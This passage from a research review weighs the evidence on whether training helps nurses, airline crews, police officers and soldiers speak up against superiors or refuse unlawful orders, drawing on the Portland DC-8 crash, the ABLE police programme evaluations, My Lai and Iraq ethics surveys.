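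The second finding came from the recordings of the arterial-line test. Of the 34 students, 5 identified the gloves as a breach of sterility, 6 identified the pad, and 15 identified the tube from the bin. The video scorers noticed that students who said nothing often did not seem conflicted. Some looked directly at the doctor as he broke the rules, or adjusted the unsterile pad when he asked them to.

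In the discussions afterwards, these students could not remember the breaches. Once someone described the doctor's actions, almost all of the students knew why they were dangerous, but they insisted they had not seen them happen. The researchers suggest this was *inattentional blindness*, in which people concentrating on one thing fail to see something unexpected in plain view. The students were busy with the ventilator and had no reason to expect a senior doctor to take a tube out of the rubbish.

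If that is right, many of these students failed at the first step, like the nurses in Hofling's experiment who overlooked the dose. Learning a phrase for raising objections doesn't help people who haven't noticed anything to object to. This might also explain why the distressed sister made such a difference in the earlier experiment, since she kept pointing out that something was wrong.

However, the students' accounts may not be entirely reliable. "I didn't see it" is less embarrassing to say than "I was afraid to say anything", and Milgram's participants had a similar incentive to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Researchers could check by having a fellow student, instead of the doctor, commit the same breaches in front of half the participants. If those participants overlooked the breaches just as often, attention would be the problem, but if they readily objected, the doctor's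 rank would be the likelier cause. Tracking where people look would not answer the question, because people with inattentional blindness can look straight at the thing they miss.

### What the systematic reviews conclude

Reviews that combine many studies agree that training has some effect, but disagree about how much and for whom. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023), a meta-analysis of 11 studies, reports the most favourable result. Training significantly improved how nurses spoke up about medical errors but did not significantly improve their attitudes or confidence, which suggests that people can learn to object without first becoming more confident. Courses worked best when they had structured content, used several teaching methods and allowed enough time. This fits the contrast between Raemer's 50-minute workshop and Da Silva's repeatable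 video.

O'Donovan and McAuliffe found more mixed results in 2020, when they reviewed 14 programmes meant to help hospital staff speak up or feel safe doing so. In one, trainees who had learned team skills asked more questions and were more assertive in a simulated resuscitation than a control group. In another, junior doctors' behaviour in an exercise did not significantly improve after they watched videos of senior doctors describing times they had struggled to speak up as juniors. The reviewers conclude that education alone has limited ability to change deeply rooted habits. They recommend longer programmes that combine several methods, involve the staff who will use them, and have visible support from leaders.

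In *Assertiveness in Nursing*, a 2025 review of 15 publications, nurses were more assertive when their managers and colleagues supported them. Hierarchy can also lead staff to raise objections through slower channels. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) cites a review in which East Asian nurses preferred formal reporting systems to telling a colleague directly. Such reports may prevent later errors, but they come too late to stop an injection that is about to be given.

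Even a direct objection achieves little if the senior person ignores it. There is evidence that employers sometimes disregard the concerns staff raise, and this was the background to Jones (2021), a review of 34 studies of workplace measures to encourage speaking up. Garber and colleagues want training to include senior doctors as well as residents. In most of the trials above, the researchers trained the junior person and scripted the senior one to resist, so they could not test whether teaching senior doctors to listen would have done more good.

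Later research has not settled the question. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, a 2026 review of operating-room studies, includes a Swiss trial that compared simulation training with video training. Staff reported being more willing to speak up after simulation, but neither method made them feel significantly safer doing so.

Records from real work would be better evidence than such self-reports, but they are hard to interpret. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe one course after which a hospital had markedly fewer near misses and serious events that needed investigation, and another after which staff reported more concerns about colleagues' unprofessional behaviour in each of three years. Both the fall and the rise look like success, so a hospital would need an independent count of errors to know what either means.

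## Airline crews and police officers trained to intervene

In the early 1980s, airlines began training junior crew to challenge captains, and hospitals later modelled their speaking-up courses on this training. American police forces began adopting similar training in 2014. Crashes, injuries and complaints are recorded, so researchers could in principle test whether the training works on the job in aviation and policing. In both professions, however, it spread widely before anyone had measured its effects well.

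### A warning about fuel

On 28 December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 carrying 189 people ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb of Portland, Oregon, killing ten of them. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, the crew had delayed near the airport for about an hour while they dealt with a landing-gear fault and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing.

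The crew had the information to work out how long they could keep flying. The cockpit instruments showed enough fuel for about an hour, burning roughly 220 pounds a minute, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*.

At 17:50, when the captain was planning on another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer said this would "really run us low on fuel here". A check at 17:57 showed 4,000 pounds left. The captain and first officer then spent three minutes discussing the brakes, the evacuation and how much time the flight attendants needed, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. At 18:02 the engineer said, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." He meant 3,000 pounds, which would last less than 14 minutes. The aircraft was then about five nautical miles from the airport, and it crashed at about 18:15.

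The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) mainly blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond properly to his crew's remarks about it. It listed as a contributing factor that the other two crew members either did not fully grasp how critical the fuel was or did not "successfully communicate their concern to the captain" (reprinted in Australian Aviation's *Air Safety*, 1980). These two failures call for different training. Someone who doesn't realise that 3,000 pounds means 14 minutes needs to learn to convert fuel into time, while someone who realises it but only reads out the number needs to learn to object. The Edmonton students who never challenged the failing doctor likewise kept reading the oxygen level aloud.

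A direct question can also fail, because it leaves the decision with the superior, who may answer wrongly. At Tenerife in March 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance, and his flight engineer asked whether a Pan Am aircraft had left the runway. The captain firmly answered that it had and continued the take-off. The aircraft collided, killing 583 people. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists the captain's answer among the causes.

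### What airline crews learn

After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to urge airlines to teach captains "participative management" and give the rest of the cockpit crew "assertiveness training", according to the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*. The training that developed from this is now called *crew resource management*, or CRM. Flying's *A Watershed Event* describes the crash as pivotal in CRM's spread. United started an early course in 1981, and the FAA made CRM compulsory for American airlines in the 1990s.

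CRM also covers sharing out work and keeping track of the aircraft's situation. The part closest to refusing an order is *graded assertiveness*, in which a junior crew member objects more strongly each time the captain fails to respond. One version has four steps. With invented wording, they might have gone like this at Portland:

1. Probe with a question, such as "How much longer do you plan to hold?"
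2. Alert the captain to the danger: "We have 3,000 pounds left, which is less than 14 minutes."
3. Challenge the plan: "We need to turn for the runway now."
4. Take action, by telling the controller that the aircraft is short of fuel and must land immediately.

At 18:02 the engineer got halfway through the second step, because he gave the quantity without the time.

Captains learn to make it easier for their crew to object. They might tell a new first officer before the flight that they want to hear about any doubts, or ask for the crew's views before giving their own. Crews then practise together regularly in a simulator. They fly a whole route on which problems develop, then review their decisions with an instructor.

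Airlines also rely on reporting systems that protect the people who use them. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. This mostly protects people who admit an error after the flight, while a first officer who contradicts a captain in the air depends more on how the captain and the airline react.

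### Better teamwork, uncertain effects on accidents

Reviews of CRM consistently find that crews like it and that it changes their attitudes, but its effects on real flights are less certain. In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of the training and found that trainees generally reacted well, learned from the course and behaved more as it taught. When they reviewed 28 more accounts in 2006, some from outside aviation, the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. Neither review could establish whether CRM made flying safer.

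In *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations, only some of which measured behaviour, and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Observers usually judge crews' behaviour in a simulator or on a flight where the crew know someone is assessing them. The scores cover teamwork in general, so a crew's score could rise because they shared out tasks better, even if the first officer remained reluctant to contradict the captain.

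The change in attitudes may not last either. Robert Helmreich, Ashleigh Merritt and John Wilhelm (1999), in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, report that pilots' acceptance of CRM's basic ideas declined over time, even with refresher courses. A small minority rejected CRM from the start. If some of them are captains, the training gives the least help to the first officers who most need it.

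Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but crew resource management (CRM) training explains at most part of the decline. Over the same decades airlines adopted more reliable engines, better simulators, and devices that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Nearly every large airline also adopted CRM, so researchers have no comparable group of airlines without it.

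Even with an untrained comparison group, accidents are too rare for researchers to learn quickly whether CRM prevents them. If untrained crews had one fatal accident per million flights and CRM halved that rate, researchers would need about 45 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Near misses are more common but, as in hospitals, the number recorded depends on how readily people report them.

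### George Floyd and the duty to intervene

On 25 May 2020, Derek Chauvin, a Minneapolis police officer with 19 years' service, knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes while Floyd lay handcuffed on the ground. A shop cashier had accused Floyd of paying with a counterfeit $20 bill. Two of the three other officers present, Thomas Lane and J. Alexander Kueng, were in their first days as full officers, and Chauvin had supervised Kueng's training.

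Lane and Kueng helped to hold Floyd down. Lane twice asked whether they should turn him on his side, but Chauvin kept him where he was. Kueng felt for a pulse and said he couldn't find one. The third officer, Tou Thao, had years of experience and kept onlookers back. None of the three officers stopped Chauvin, and Floyd died.

Lane and Kueng had both noticed signs of danger, but Lane asked a question and Kueng stated a fact, much as the flight engineers had done at Tenerife and Portland. Neither told Chauvin to get off Floyd. A state jury convicted Chauvin of murder. A federal court convicted the other three officers of violating Floyd's rights, and two of them specifically of failing to intervene (Pelfrey, 2024, *Sergeant Coffee Needs You*).

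A *duty to intervene* requires police officers to stop a colleague who is using excessive force, which goes further than refusing to take part. If Lane had let go of Floyd's legs, he would have refused to take part, but Chauvin could have gone on kneeling. Minneapolis had imposed this duty in 2016, before Floyd died. Some states have since passed laws that punish officers who fail to intervene, with penalties from discipline to criminal charges. Even so, officers may hesitate, especially when the other officer is a superior, according to Conduit Street's *Active Bystander Training Helps Police Officers with Peer Intervention* (2024).

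Ervin Staub, a psychologist who studies why bystanders stay passive, believes that training he helped develop would have taught the other officers how to intervene with Chauvin. *The Code of Intervention*, which reports his view, also mentions that Chauvin had received 18 formal complaints, only one of which led to a reprimand. A new officer who knew of such a record could reasonably doubt that the department would support an objection, and training in what to say would not have removed that doubt.

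### From New Orleans to more than 400 agencies

In 2014 Staub and other experts helped the New Orleans police create Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC), a programme that aims to prevent mistakes and misconduct and to look after officers' health. According to the department's *NOPD EPIC Presentation*, EPIC authorises officers to intervene whatever the other person's rank, teaches them how, and protects them when they do. Aronie and Lopez (2017), in *Keeping Each Other Safe*, argued that other police forces needed this kind of training as part of a wider change in culture.

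Its successor is Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement, or ABLE, run by Georgetown Law with the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Officers take an eight-hour course and then at least two hours of refresher training a year. The course teaches them to "Notice, Decide, Act", which resembles the four steps to a refusal. It also teaches the airlines' sequence of probing, alerting, challenging and taking action, and how to accept an intervention as well as make one. Georgetown Law recommends training senior commanders first. To join, a police force must supply letters of support from its chief, its local government and two community groups.

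ABLE grew quickly after Floyd's death. Georgetown chose the first 34 agencies in September 2020, according to *Police Departments Across Country Embrace Active Bystandership to Prevent Harm* (2020). Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project* reports that more than 400 have now adopted it. They are a small share of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, but they include several big-city forces.

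Georgetown Law acknowledges that success is hard to measure because nothing newsworthy happens when an intervention works. As evidence, it cites research on bystanders, the experience of officers in New Orleans, and airlines, where it considers the approach proven. However, the reviews of CRM could not establish an effect on safety. Researchers can look for an effect without newsworthy cases by comparing trained officers with similar untrained ones. If interventions prevent much excessive force, the trained officers should use less of it.

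### What officers said after the training

Baltimore has its own EPIC programme, and researchers surveyed officers there immediately after the course, receiving 1,753 usable responses. The Police Foundation's *Do something. Do the right thing* (2021) reports that 82% said they were more likely to intervene. Fewer felt able to intervene with supervisors (79%) than with peers (86%), and only 42% said they would raise a moral issue if doing so put them or others in jeopardy. The students in Palermo predicted their own behaviour badly, so these figures may be much too high.

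New Jersey provides a larger test because it required all its officers to take ABLE and a separate course on calming tense encounters. About 29,500 officers, or 95%, completed ABLE. Isaza, Motz and colleagues surveyed officers before the course, just after it, and one and two years later (*Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey*, 2025).

| | Before | Just after | One year later | Two years later |
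|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 15,142 | 12,623 | 593 | 213 |
| Response rate | 53% | 44% | 8% | 3% |
| Average number of intervention activities in the past three months | 1.83 | Not asked | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| Had used ABLE strategies in the past 60 days | Not asked | Not asked | 10% | 15% |
| Said ABLE made them more likely to consider intervening | Not asked | Not asked | 64% | 55% |

Most officers (88%) were satisfied with the course. Their attitudes shifted slightly in the intended direction on almost every question. Average support for intervening rose from 3.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Officers had given fairly favourable answers before the course, which left limited room for improvement. They also took the second survey within hours or days of the first, when they knew which answers the instructors wanted.

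Officers reported fewer interventions one year after the training than before it, and about the same number after two years. The measure is also loose, because one of the nine activities it counts is taking a calming breath. Too few officers answered the later surveys to tell whether behaviour changed across the state. Officers who don't work on patrol, and have fewer chances to intervene, were overrepresented among those who replied.

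The first survey gives another reason to distrust officers' counts of their own interventions. In the previous three months, 30% said they had intervened to prevent a colleague's mistake, but only 15% said a colleague had done the same for them. Every intervention has a recipient, so a few officers may have received several each, or many officers may have objected so gently that their colleagues didn't notice. If the second explanation is right, a course should have officers practise until the other person recognises the objection.

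Pelfrey found a more encouraging change in another evaluation. He surveyed officers early in a programme and about a year later, and held focus groups with officers and supervisors. Many officers resisted the idea at first, but a year later they endorsed it much more strongly and said they intervened more often. Early resistance is therefore a poor reason to abandon a course. However, officers may report more interventions without behaving differently, because they have learned to count a quiet word with a colleague as one.

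### What the records show

Baltimore's records don't show the improvement that officers expected from the training. The Police Foundation's *"Do Something. Do The Right Thing" Part II* (2022) analyses monthly figures from 2017 to 2021, adjusting for arrests, Covid cases and the period after George Floyd's murder. Use of force was already falling before the training and did not fall faster afterwards. Complaints were already rising and continued to rise. Referrals of officers for early help with their problems did not change significantly.

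The analysis could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers counted every month from November 2020 onwards as post-training, but the training ran until April 2021, so many officers had not yet taken the course in the early months. The pandemic and the protests of 2020 also changed how often the police met the public and how readily people complained. The researchers had no similar city without the training to compare against, so they could not say what would have happened without it.

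New Jersey's records run to the end of 2024 and cover more than 500 agencies. *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey* (Corsaro, Isaza and colleagues, 2025) compared uses of force before and after each part of the state finished training, and found no change in the total after six, nine or twelve months. Officers filed 17,791 reports of force in 2024, 2.6% more than in 2018. Injuries to members of the public rose modestly in the year after training.

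These increases don't show that the training did harm. Arrests and serious crime were also rising, and injuries rose roughly in line with the use of force. Reports of force against Hispanic people increased significantly, but the National Policing Institute's *Changes in Police Use of Force Following Statewide Reform Efforts* attributes this mainly to a change in how officers recorded ethnicity. The state introduced a new reporting system, a new policy on force and the second course at about the same time.

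The result is more disappointing because Robin Engel and colleagues had found in 2022 that the second course reduced the use of force by 28% in Louisville, Kentucky. New Jersey combined that course with ABLE and a stricter policy, but saw no general fall in the use of force. Uneven teaching may be part of the reason, since Isaza, McManus and Marston found in interviews that local agencies had not delivered the training consistently.

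One finding favours ABLE. Agencies in counties that followed its curriculum more closely used force less often and injured fewer people, but only among agencies where force and injuries were already low. Careful teaching of the other course did not go with less force, which suggests that the finding doesn't simply reflect well-run counties having both better teaching and calmer police. The researchers tested many such relationships, so this one could still be due to chance.

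Complaints are even less informative. New Jersey's agencies received 2,504 complaints of improper force from 2021 to 2023 and upheld 19. Even if ABLE had halved the number of justified complaints, the drop would have been hard to detect with so few upheld.

Georgetown has described a randomised trial that could give a clearer answer. Researchers assign groups of officers to ABLE training or to a comparison group, then examine use of force, complaints and survey responses. Assigning whole groups makes sense because a trained officer may influence untrained partners. In 2026, Georgetown still listed the trial as in progress, without results.

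Even a good result might not apply everywhere. American Institutes for Research's *Effectiveness of Reform Efforts Focused on Police Use of Force and Complaints* combines 18 studies of various police reforms. Use of force and complaints fell significantly when officers or departments had volunteered, but not when participation was compulsory. Most police forces join ABLE voluntarily, but New Jersey's were required to. Volunteers may learn more because they want to, or they may work in places that were ready to improve anyway.

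### Training the person in charge

Airlines train captains as well as junior crew, whereas researchers in most of the hospital trials trained only junior staff. Training captains probably matters because a captain who welcomes a challenge makes speaking up less risky and is more likely to act on it. At Portland, the engineer's remark would have been enough to alert a captain who was listening for warnings from the crew.

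ABLE also teaches officers to accept interventions, and EPIC promises to protect officers who intervene, so the two professions differ less in what they teach than in what happens after the training. Pilots regularly return to the simulator with the rest of a crew. In New Jersey, nearly half of the officers who answered the later surveys said their supervisor mentioned ABLE once a month or less. In Baltimore, 70% of officers expected a supervisor to support them if they intervened, and 76% expected fellow officers to do so.

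Pilots have other advantages that police training cannot copy. A captain who ignores a fuel warning will be in any crash that follows, while an officer who ignores a colleague's objection is seldom the one who gets hurt. Both pilots can also read the same fuel gauge, but two officers struggling with a suspect may honestly disagree about how much force they need.

None of the airline or police studies described here isolates the effect of training superiors or of protecting people who object. CRM, EPIC and ABLE all combine both with assertiveness training. Isaza and colleagues call for research that varies how much supervisors reinforce the training. A stronger experiment would randomly assign police squads to have only their junior officers trained, only their sergeants, both or neither. If training the sergeants alone worked nearly as well as training everyone, a force could get most of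 the benefit by training far fewer people.

Such an experiment should also count mistaken interventions, which none of these police evaluations did. A first officer who wrongly insists on abandoning a landing usually wastes some fuel and a few minutes, but a police officer who wrongly pulls a colleague away from an armed suspect could get someone killed. In New Jersey, 21% of officers thought the decision-making method in the other course might make officers hesitate when they needed to act. Researchers could test this concern by adding simulated encounters in which the senior officer's use of force is justified.

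## Soldiers: ethics training in Iraq and what US troops say they would refuse

Armies have taught the law of war for decades, but they know even less than police forces about whether their training leads anyone to refuse an unlawful order. Plainly criminal orders are rare, and the people who give them have good reason to leave no record. Investigators and courts did, however, reconstruct the My Lai massacre in detail. Soldiers from one company received the same orders, and some fired while others refused.

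### My Lai, 1968

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered the village of My Lai in South Vietnam, expecting to fight enemy troops. The soldiers met almost no resistance and killed several hundred unarmed villagers, most of them women, children and old men. The US Army later estimated 347 deaths, while the memorial at the site lists 504 names.

Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to shoot villagers they had rounded up, and he fired too. Paul Meadlo obeyed, and witnesses remembered him weeping as he shot. James Dursi refused to fire on people in a ditch, and Robert Maples refused to use his machine gun on them. Calley and others continued the killing despite these refusals.

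Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, interrupted the killing by landing between a group of villagers and the soldiers advancing on them. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if the soldiers shot at the villagers. He got other pilots to help fly the group to safety, then reported the killing to his superiors, who ordered the company to stop. Calley outranked Thompson but did not command him. Thompson also had his crew's support, and he could see the bodies from the air. Milgram's participants likewise refused more often when the person in authority was at a distance or when others refused too.

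The Army's inquiry into the My Lai massacre, led by Lieutenant General William Peers, reported in 1970 that the troops had received inadequate training in the law of war and in protecting civilians. It also blamed poor leadership and hostility towards the Vietnamese. Better training might have helped, but a lack of training doesn't explain why Dursi and Maples refused and Meadlo obeyed, since all three served in the same company.

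### What soldiers reported in Iraq

In November 2005, US Marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha. In 2006, General George Casey, the commander in Iraq, asked for an assessment of his troops' ethics, and the Army added questions on the subject to its annual survey of soldiers' mental health. Warner (2011), in *Engaged Leadership*, calls this the first systematic assessment of battlefield ethics in a combat zone since the Second World War.

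Of the 1,320 soldiers who answered in 2006, 13% said they had unnecessarily damaged private property, and 6% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian. Only 44% said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. A survey of 2,195 soldiers in 2007 produced similar figures.

Most of these troops had already received some ethics training. *Battlefield ethics training* (Thompson and Jetly, 2014) reports that about 80% of the soldiers and marines in the first survey said they had learned how to treat civilians properly, yet about a quarter had faced situations in which they weren't sure how to respond. In focus groups, soldiers complained that slide-show briefings didn't work and said they wanted to hear from their own leaders and from people who had deployed before.

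### A lesson from the soldiers' own leaders

Major General Rick Lynch, who commanded a division in central Iraq, responded by ordering a new course for all his troops. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, describe how it worked:

1. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until the course reached every soldier.
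2. In small groups, the leader went over the Army's values, the basic rules of the law of war and the results of the earlier surveys.
3. The group watched short clips from feature films. In one from *Platoon*, soldiers attack villagers in a rage. In one from *Black Hawk Down*, they have to work out whether a child is an enemy fighter.
4. The leader used a script to discuss each clip and could relate it to problems the unit was facing.

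The session took 60 to 90 minutes. To evaluate it, the researchers compared two anonymous surveys of one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. In August 2007, three or four months into a 15-month deployment, 397 soldiers answered the first. The training took place that winter. Three or four months after it, the researchers randomly selected 500 soldiers, and 421 answered the second survey.

| | Before training | After training |
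|---|---|---|
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Insulted or cursed at civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a member of their unit mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Stopped a member of their unit from mistreating a civilian | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Would report a member of their unit for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
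| Would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |

Most of these changes are too large to be chance, except the falls in hitting or kicking civilians and in stopping a comrade. So few soldiers admitted to violence that the study could easily have missed a real drop. Even after the course, more than a third of soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

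After the training, fewer soldiers reported stopping a comrade from mistreating a civilian, perhaps only because there was less mistreatment to stop. Before the training, 34 soldiers had seen mistreatment and 20 had stopped it. Afterwards, 12 had seen it and 12 had stopped it. These numbers are small, and the researchers don't report how many soldiers said they had both seen and stopped mistreatment.

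The training may not have caused the improvement. Every brigade in the division took the course, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. The surveys before and after the training used separate samples, and nobody could link individual answers. Thompson and Jetly mistakenly describe the study as comparing the same soldiers before and after, which would have been stronger evidence.

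One rival explanation is that the war became quieter. Warner and colleagues found that soldiers who had seen more combat were more likely to mistreat civilians, and that combat was a stronger predictor than post-traumatic stress. They considered the two samples comparable partly because both reported similar amounts of combat over their whole deployment. But the second group had been in Iraq several months longer, so if attacks had continued at the same rate, more of that group should have experienced one. Instead, about half of each group had come under attack or ambush. Violence across Iraq fell steeply between the summer of 2007 and early 2008, and soldiers who face fewer attacks probably also break fewer doors and lose their tempers less often.

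Warner and colleagues reply that soldiers who had been in Iraq longer generally behaved worse and were less willing to report a comrade. This suggests that soldiers didn't simply improve with experience, but a calmer war could still have contributed to the improvement. It would explain the fall in misconduct better than the 23-percentage-point rise in willingness to report it.

The rise in willingness to report may also reflect soldiers giving the answer their leaders had taught them was right. The surveys were anonymous and the second came months after the course, which probably reduced the temptation to please. But no one checked the answers against complaints, investigations or what Iraqi civilians said. A division could get better evidence by training a randomly chosen half of its companies three months before the rest, then comparing the two halves before the second took the course.

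### Obeying a leader who teaches restraint

The study did not measure whether soldiers would refuse an order. The closest question was whether they had stopped a fellow member of their unit, who need not have been a superior. The published outline of the course does not discuss unlawful orders. It comes closest in the section on looting, where the leader explains that commanders might use looting to spread fear and that this violates the law of war.

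Warner attributes much of the course's success to having each soldier's immediate supervisor teach it, rather than a lawyer, a chaplain or a senior officer. The supervisor could explain how he expected his own men to behave. The course may therefore have worked through obedience, with soldiers treating civilians better because they knew what their supervisor wanted.

That would still be valuable, because much misconduct in war comes from frightened or angry soldiers acting without orders, and a respected sergeant may be the best person to restrain them. But a leader can also use that influence to encourage misconduct. On the evening before the My Lai massacre, the company's captain briefed his men. Several later testified that he had told them to kill everyone in the village, which he denied. If his men understood him that way, they too had heard from their own leader what he expected.

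Warner hopes that leaders can get soldiers to commit to the standard rather than just comply with it, so that they hold one another to it when no leader is present. The increased willingness to report comrades is some sign of this. Soldiers who have committed to the standard might also hold their sergeant to it, but reporting an equal is much easier than defying a superior.

An exercise could help show whether soldiers are committed to what the course taught or are only obeying the sergeant who taught it. Some months after the course, that sergeant would give his squad a series of lawful orders and one unlawful one, such as an order to beat an actor playing a prisoner. Squads that had not taken the course would receive the same orders from their own sergeants. If the trained soldiers refused the unlawful order more often and still followed the lawful ones, they would have learned more than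 to do what their sergeant wants.

### Law-of-war training in other armies

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has changed its view on how far soldiers should rely on their own judgement. Its 2004 study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, found that combatants could accept humanitarian rules in principle and still break them. It gave little weight to soldiers' personal ethics and recommended clear rules, clear orders and strict punishment. That approach relies on obedience to prevent atrocities, so it offers little protection when a commander orders them.

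In 2018 the Red Cross published *The Roots of Restraint in War*, which gives soldiers' own values more weight. It concludes that writing the law into regulations is necessary but not enough. Instructors should also connect the law to soldiers' sense of honour and professional identity, and armies should pay attention to the junior sergeants and corporals who shape attitudes in small units. If soldiers see killing a prisoner as shameful for someone in their profession, they have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on what their commander wants. This evidence helps explain how soldiers come to accept rules, but it doesn't measure how often trained soldiers refuse unlawful orders.

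Loyalty to comrades can weaken soldiers' support for rules they otherwise accept. Between 2008 and 2010, the Canadian military surveyed troops from five task forces sent to Afghanistan and received 2,512 responses. Soldiers agreed more with statements about the law alone than with statements that set it against loyalty to their comrades. The lowest ranks agreed least with both kinds of statement.

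The Canadians were also more willing to intervene than to report. Depending on the task force, 73% to 92% said they might or would report comrades to stop them mistreating civilians, while 85% to 97% said they might or would intervene. These figures are far higher than the American ones, but they include soldiers who said only that they might act. The preference for intervening suggests that soldiers would accept a course on stopping a comrade more readily than one on reporting him.

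General ethics education has a mixed record. A 2020 study of 132 senior military and civilian students at the US National Defense University found that a semester there did not change how they reasoned about moral problems. Another study surveyed 55 new Marines three times over six weeks while they took part in a martial-arts programme that combines fighting skills with discussions of ethics. The longer they had been in training, the more willing they were to act unethically and to approve when other Marines did. They were also going through the rest of their military training, so the programme may not have caused the change.

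Thompson and Jetly want armies to move some ethics training out of the classroom and into demanding field exercises. They cite research showing that fear, exhaustion and time pressure narrow people's attention and make careful reasoning harder. A soldier who can explain the law at a desk may fail to recognise a moral problem after several nights without sleep. Their proposal is sensible, but the research they cite mainly shows why practice under stress might be needed and does little to show that it would work.

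A Norwegian exercise reported in 2001 shows what such training would have to overcome. Instructors kept 44 officer cadets awake for most of a week and then, having secretly disabled the weapons, told them to attack a camp with live ammunition. The cadets expected lifelike dummies, but the figures were people, who began moving around in plain view before the order to fire.

Of the 44 cadets, 26 tried to fire. More than half of them said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual, while 11 had noticed something, such as movement, and pulled the trigger anyway. The other 18 held their fire, and 16 of them had realised that the figures were alive. Only one of those 16 tried to warn the others.

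The order was a dangerous mistake, not a plainly criminal command, and every cadet was exhausted, so the exercise can't separate obedience from fatigue. But it recorded what soldiers actually did, and it shows that they failed at different steps. Many didn't notice the danger, some noticed it and fired, and 15 refused silently while their teammates were trying to shoot. Like Dursi and Maples at My Lai, the 15 refused to kill but did not protect anyone from the others. Soldiers could easily practise shouting "Cease fire!" in an exercise like this.

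### What US troops say they would refuse

In June 2025, political scientist Charli Carpenter's research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", and another 11% didn't know or wouldn't comment. UMass Amherst describes the remaining 80% as understanding their duty.

Many respondents could also give examples of unlawful orders. In *Just follow orders or obey the law?*, Carpenter and Santoso report that 26% mentioned, unprompted, harming civilians. Another 15% gave other examples, such as torturing prisoners. About a quarter wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional.

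The troops' answers about specific orders were less reassuring. In one group, 69% said they would follow an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, compared with 56% in another group that first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Many people must have accepted the general duty and still been willing to bomb the city. Suppose that 80% of those who first saw the bombing question recognised the duty, as in the whole sample. Even if the other 20% would all have dropped the bomb, at least 49% of the group recognised the duty and would still have bombed the city.

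Several explanations could account for this gap:

- *The general question asks for very little.* A soldier can reject obeying "any order" while thinking of only one or two extreme exceptions.
- *Some troops may not have considered the bombing unlawful.* They may have presumed it lawful, as American military rules often allow, because they assumed that the president had approved it and that lawyers had reviewed it. Others may have thought of Hiroshima as a precedent.
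- *Some may have thought the order unlawful and expected to obey it anyway.* Carpenter and Santoso point to the social and institutional pressure on troops to obey, and to how little training most of them receive in the law of war.

These explanations call for different training. Soldiers who believe the bombing is lawful need to learn how the law applies to an attack on a city, while those who know it is unlawful but would still obey need help resisting the pressure to obey. The survey would be more useful if it also included a question about whether respondents thought each order was lawful.

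The effect of the earlier questions suggests that some troops knew the rule but didn't think of it until they were reminded. Shelton reached a similar conclusion about the volunteers who had read about Milgram. In another part of the survey, telling troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. A briefing before an operation could easily include reminders like these.

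However, the troops answered the questions about duty and about orders in the same survey. They had just written about unlawful orders, so they could guess what the researchers had in mind, or they may have wanted to appear consistent. The Edmonton students who wrote about resisting obedience a week before their simulation were no more likely to challenge the doctor. Researchers could test whether a reminder lasts by asking the questions about duty in a separate survey some weeks earlier.

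The survey also can't show whether troops would act as they say they would. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Carpenter as calling it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. The students in Palermo greatly overestimated how often they would refuse, so the share of troops who would obey could be higher than 69%. Carpenter and Santoso call their results preliminary and don't explain how they chose the sample, which is another reason to treat the percentages as approximate.

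Between a third and a half of respondents, depending on the order, said they would disobey orders to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city. Some would confront their superior, but others imagined creating a diversion, deserting or "becoming violently ill". Carpenter and Santoso cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead on real cases of disobedience. She found that even indirect resistance can give others courage, but that people who openly stand by their refusal are the most effective.

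Carpenter and Santoso also report no results for lawful orders, so the drop from 69% to 56% could partly reflect suspicion of orders in general. Adding a few ordinary orders to the questionnaire would show whether it does.

### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services, told American troops in a video, "You can refuse illegal orders" and "You must refuse illegal orders". President Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death".

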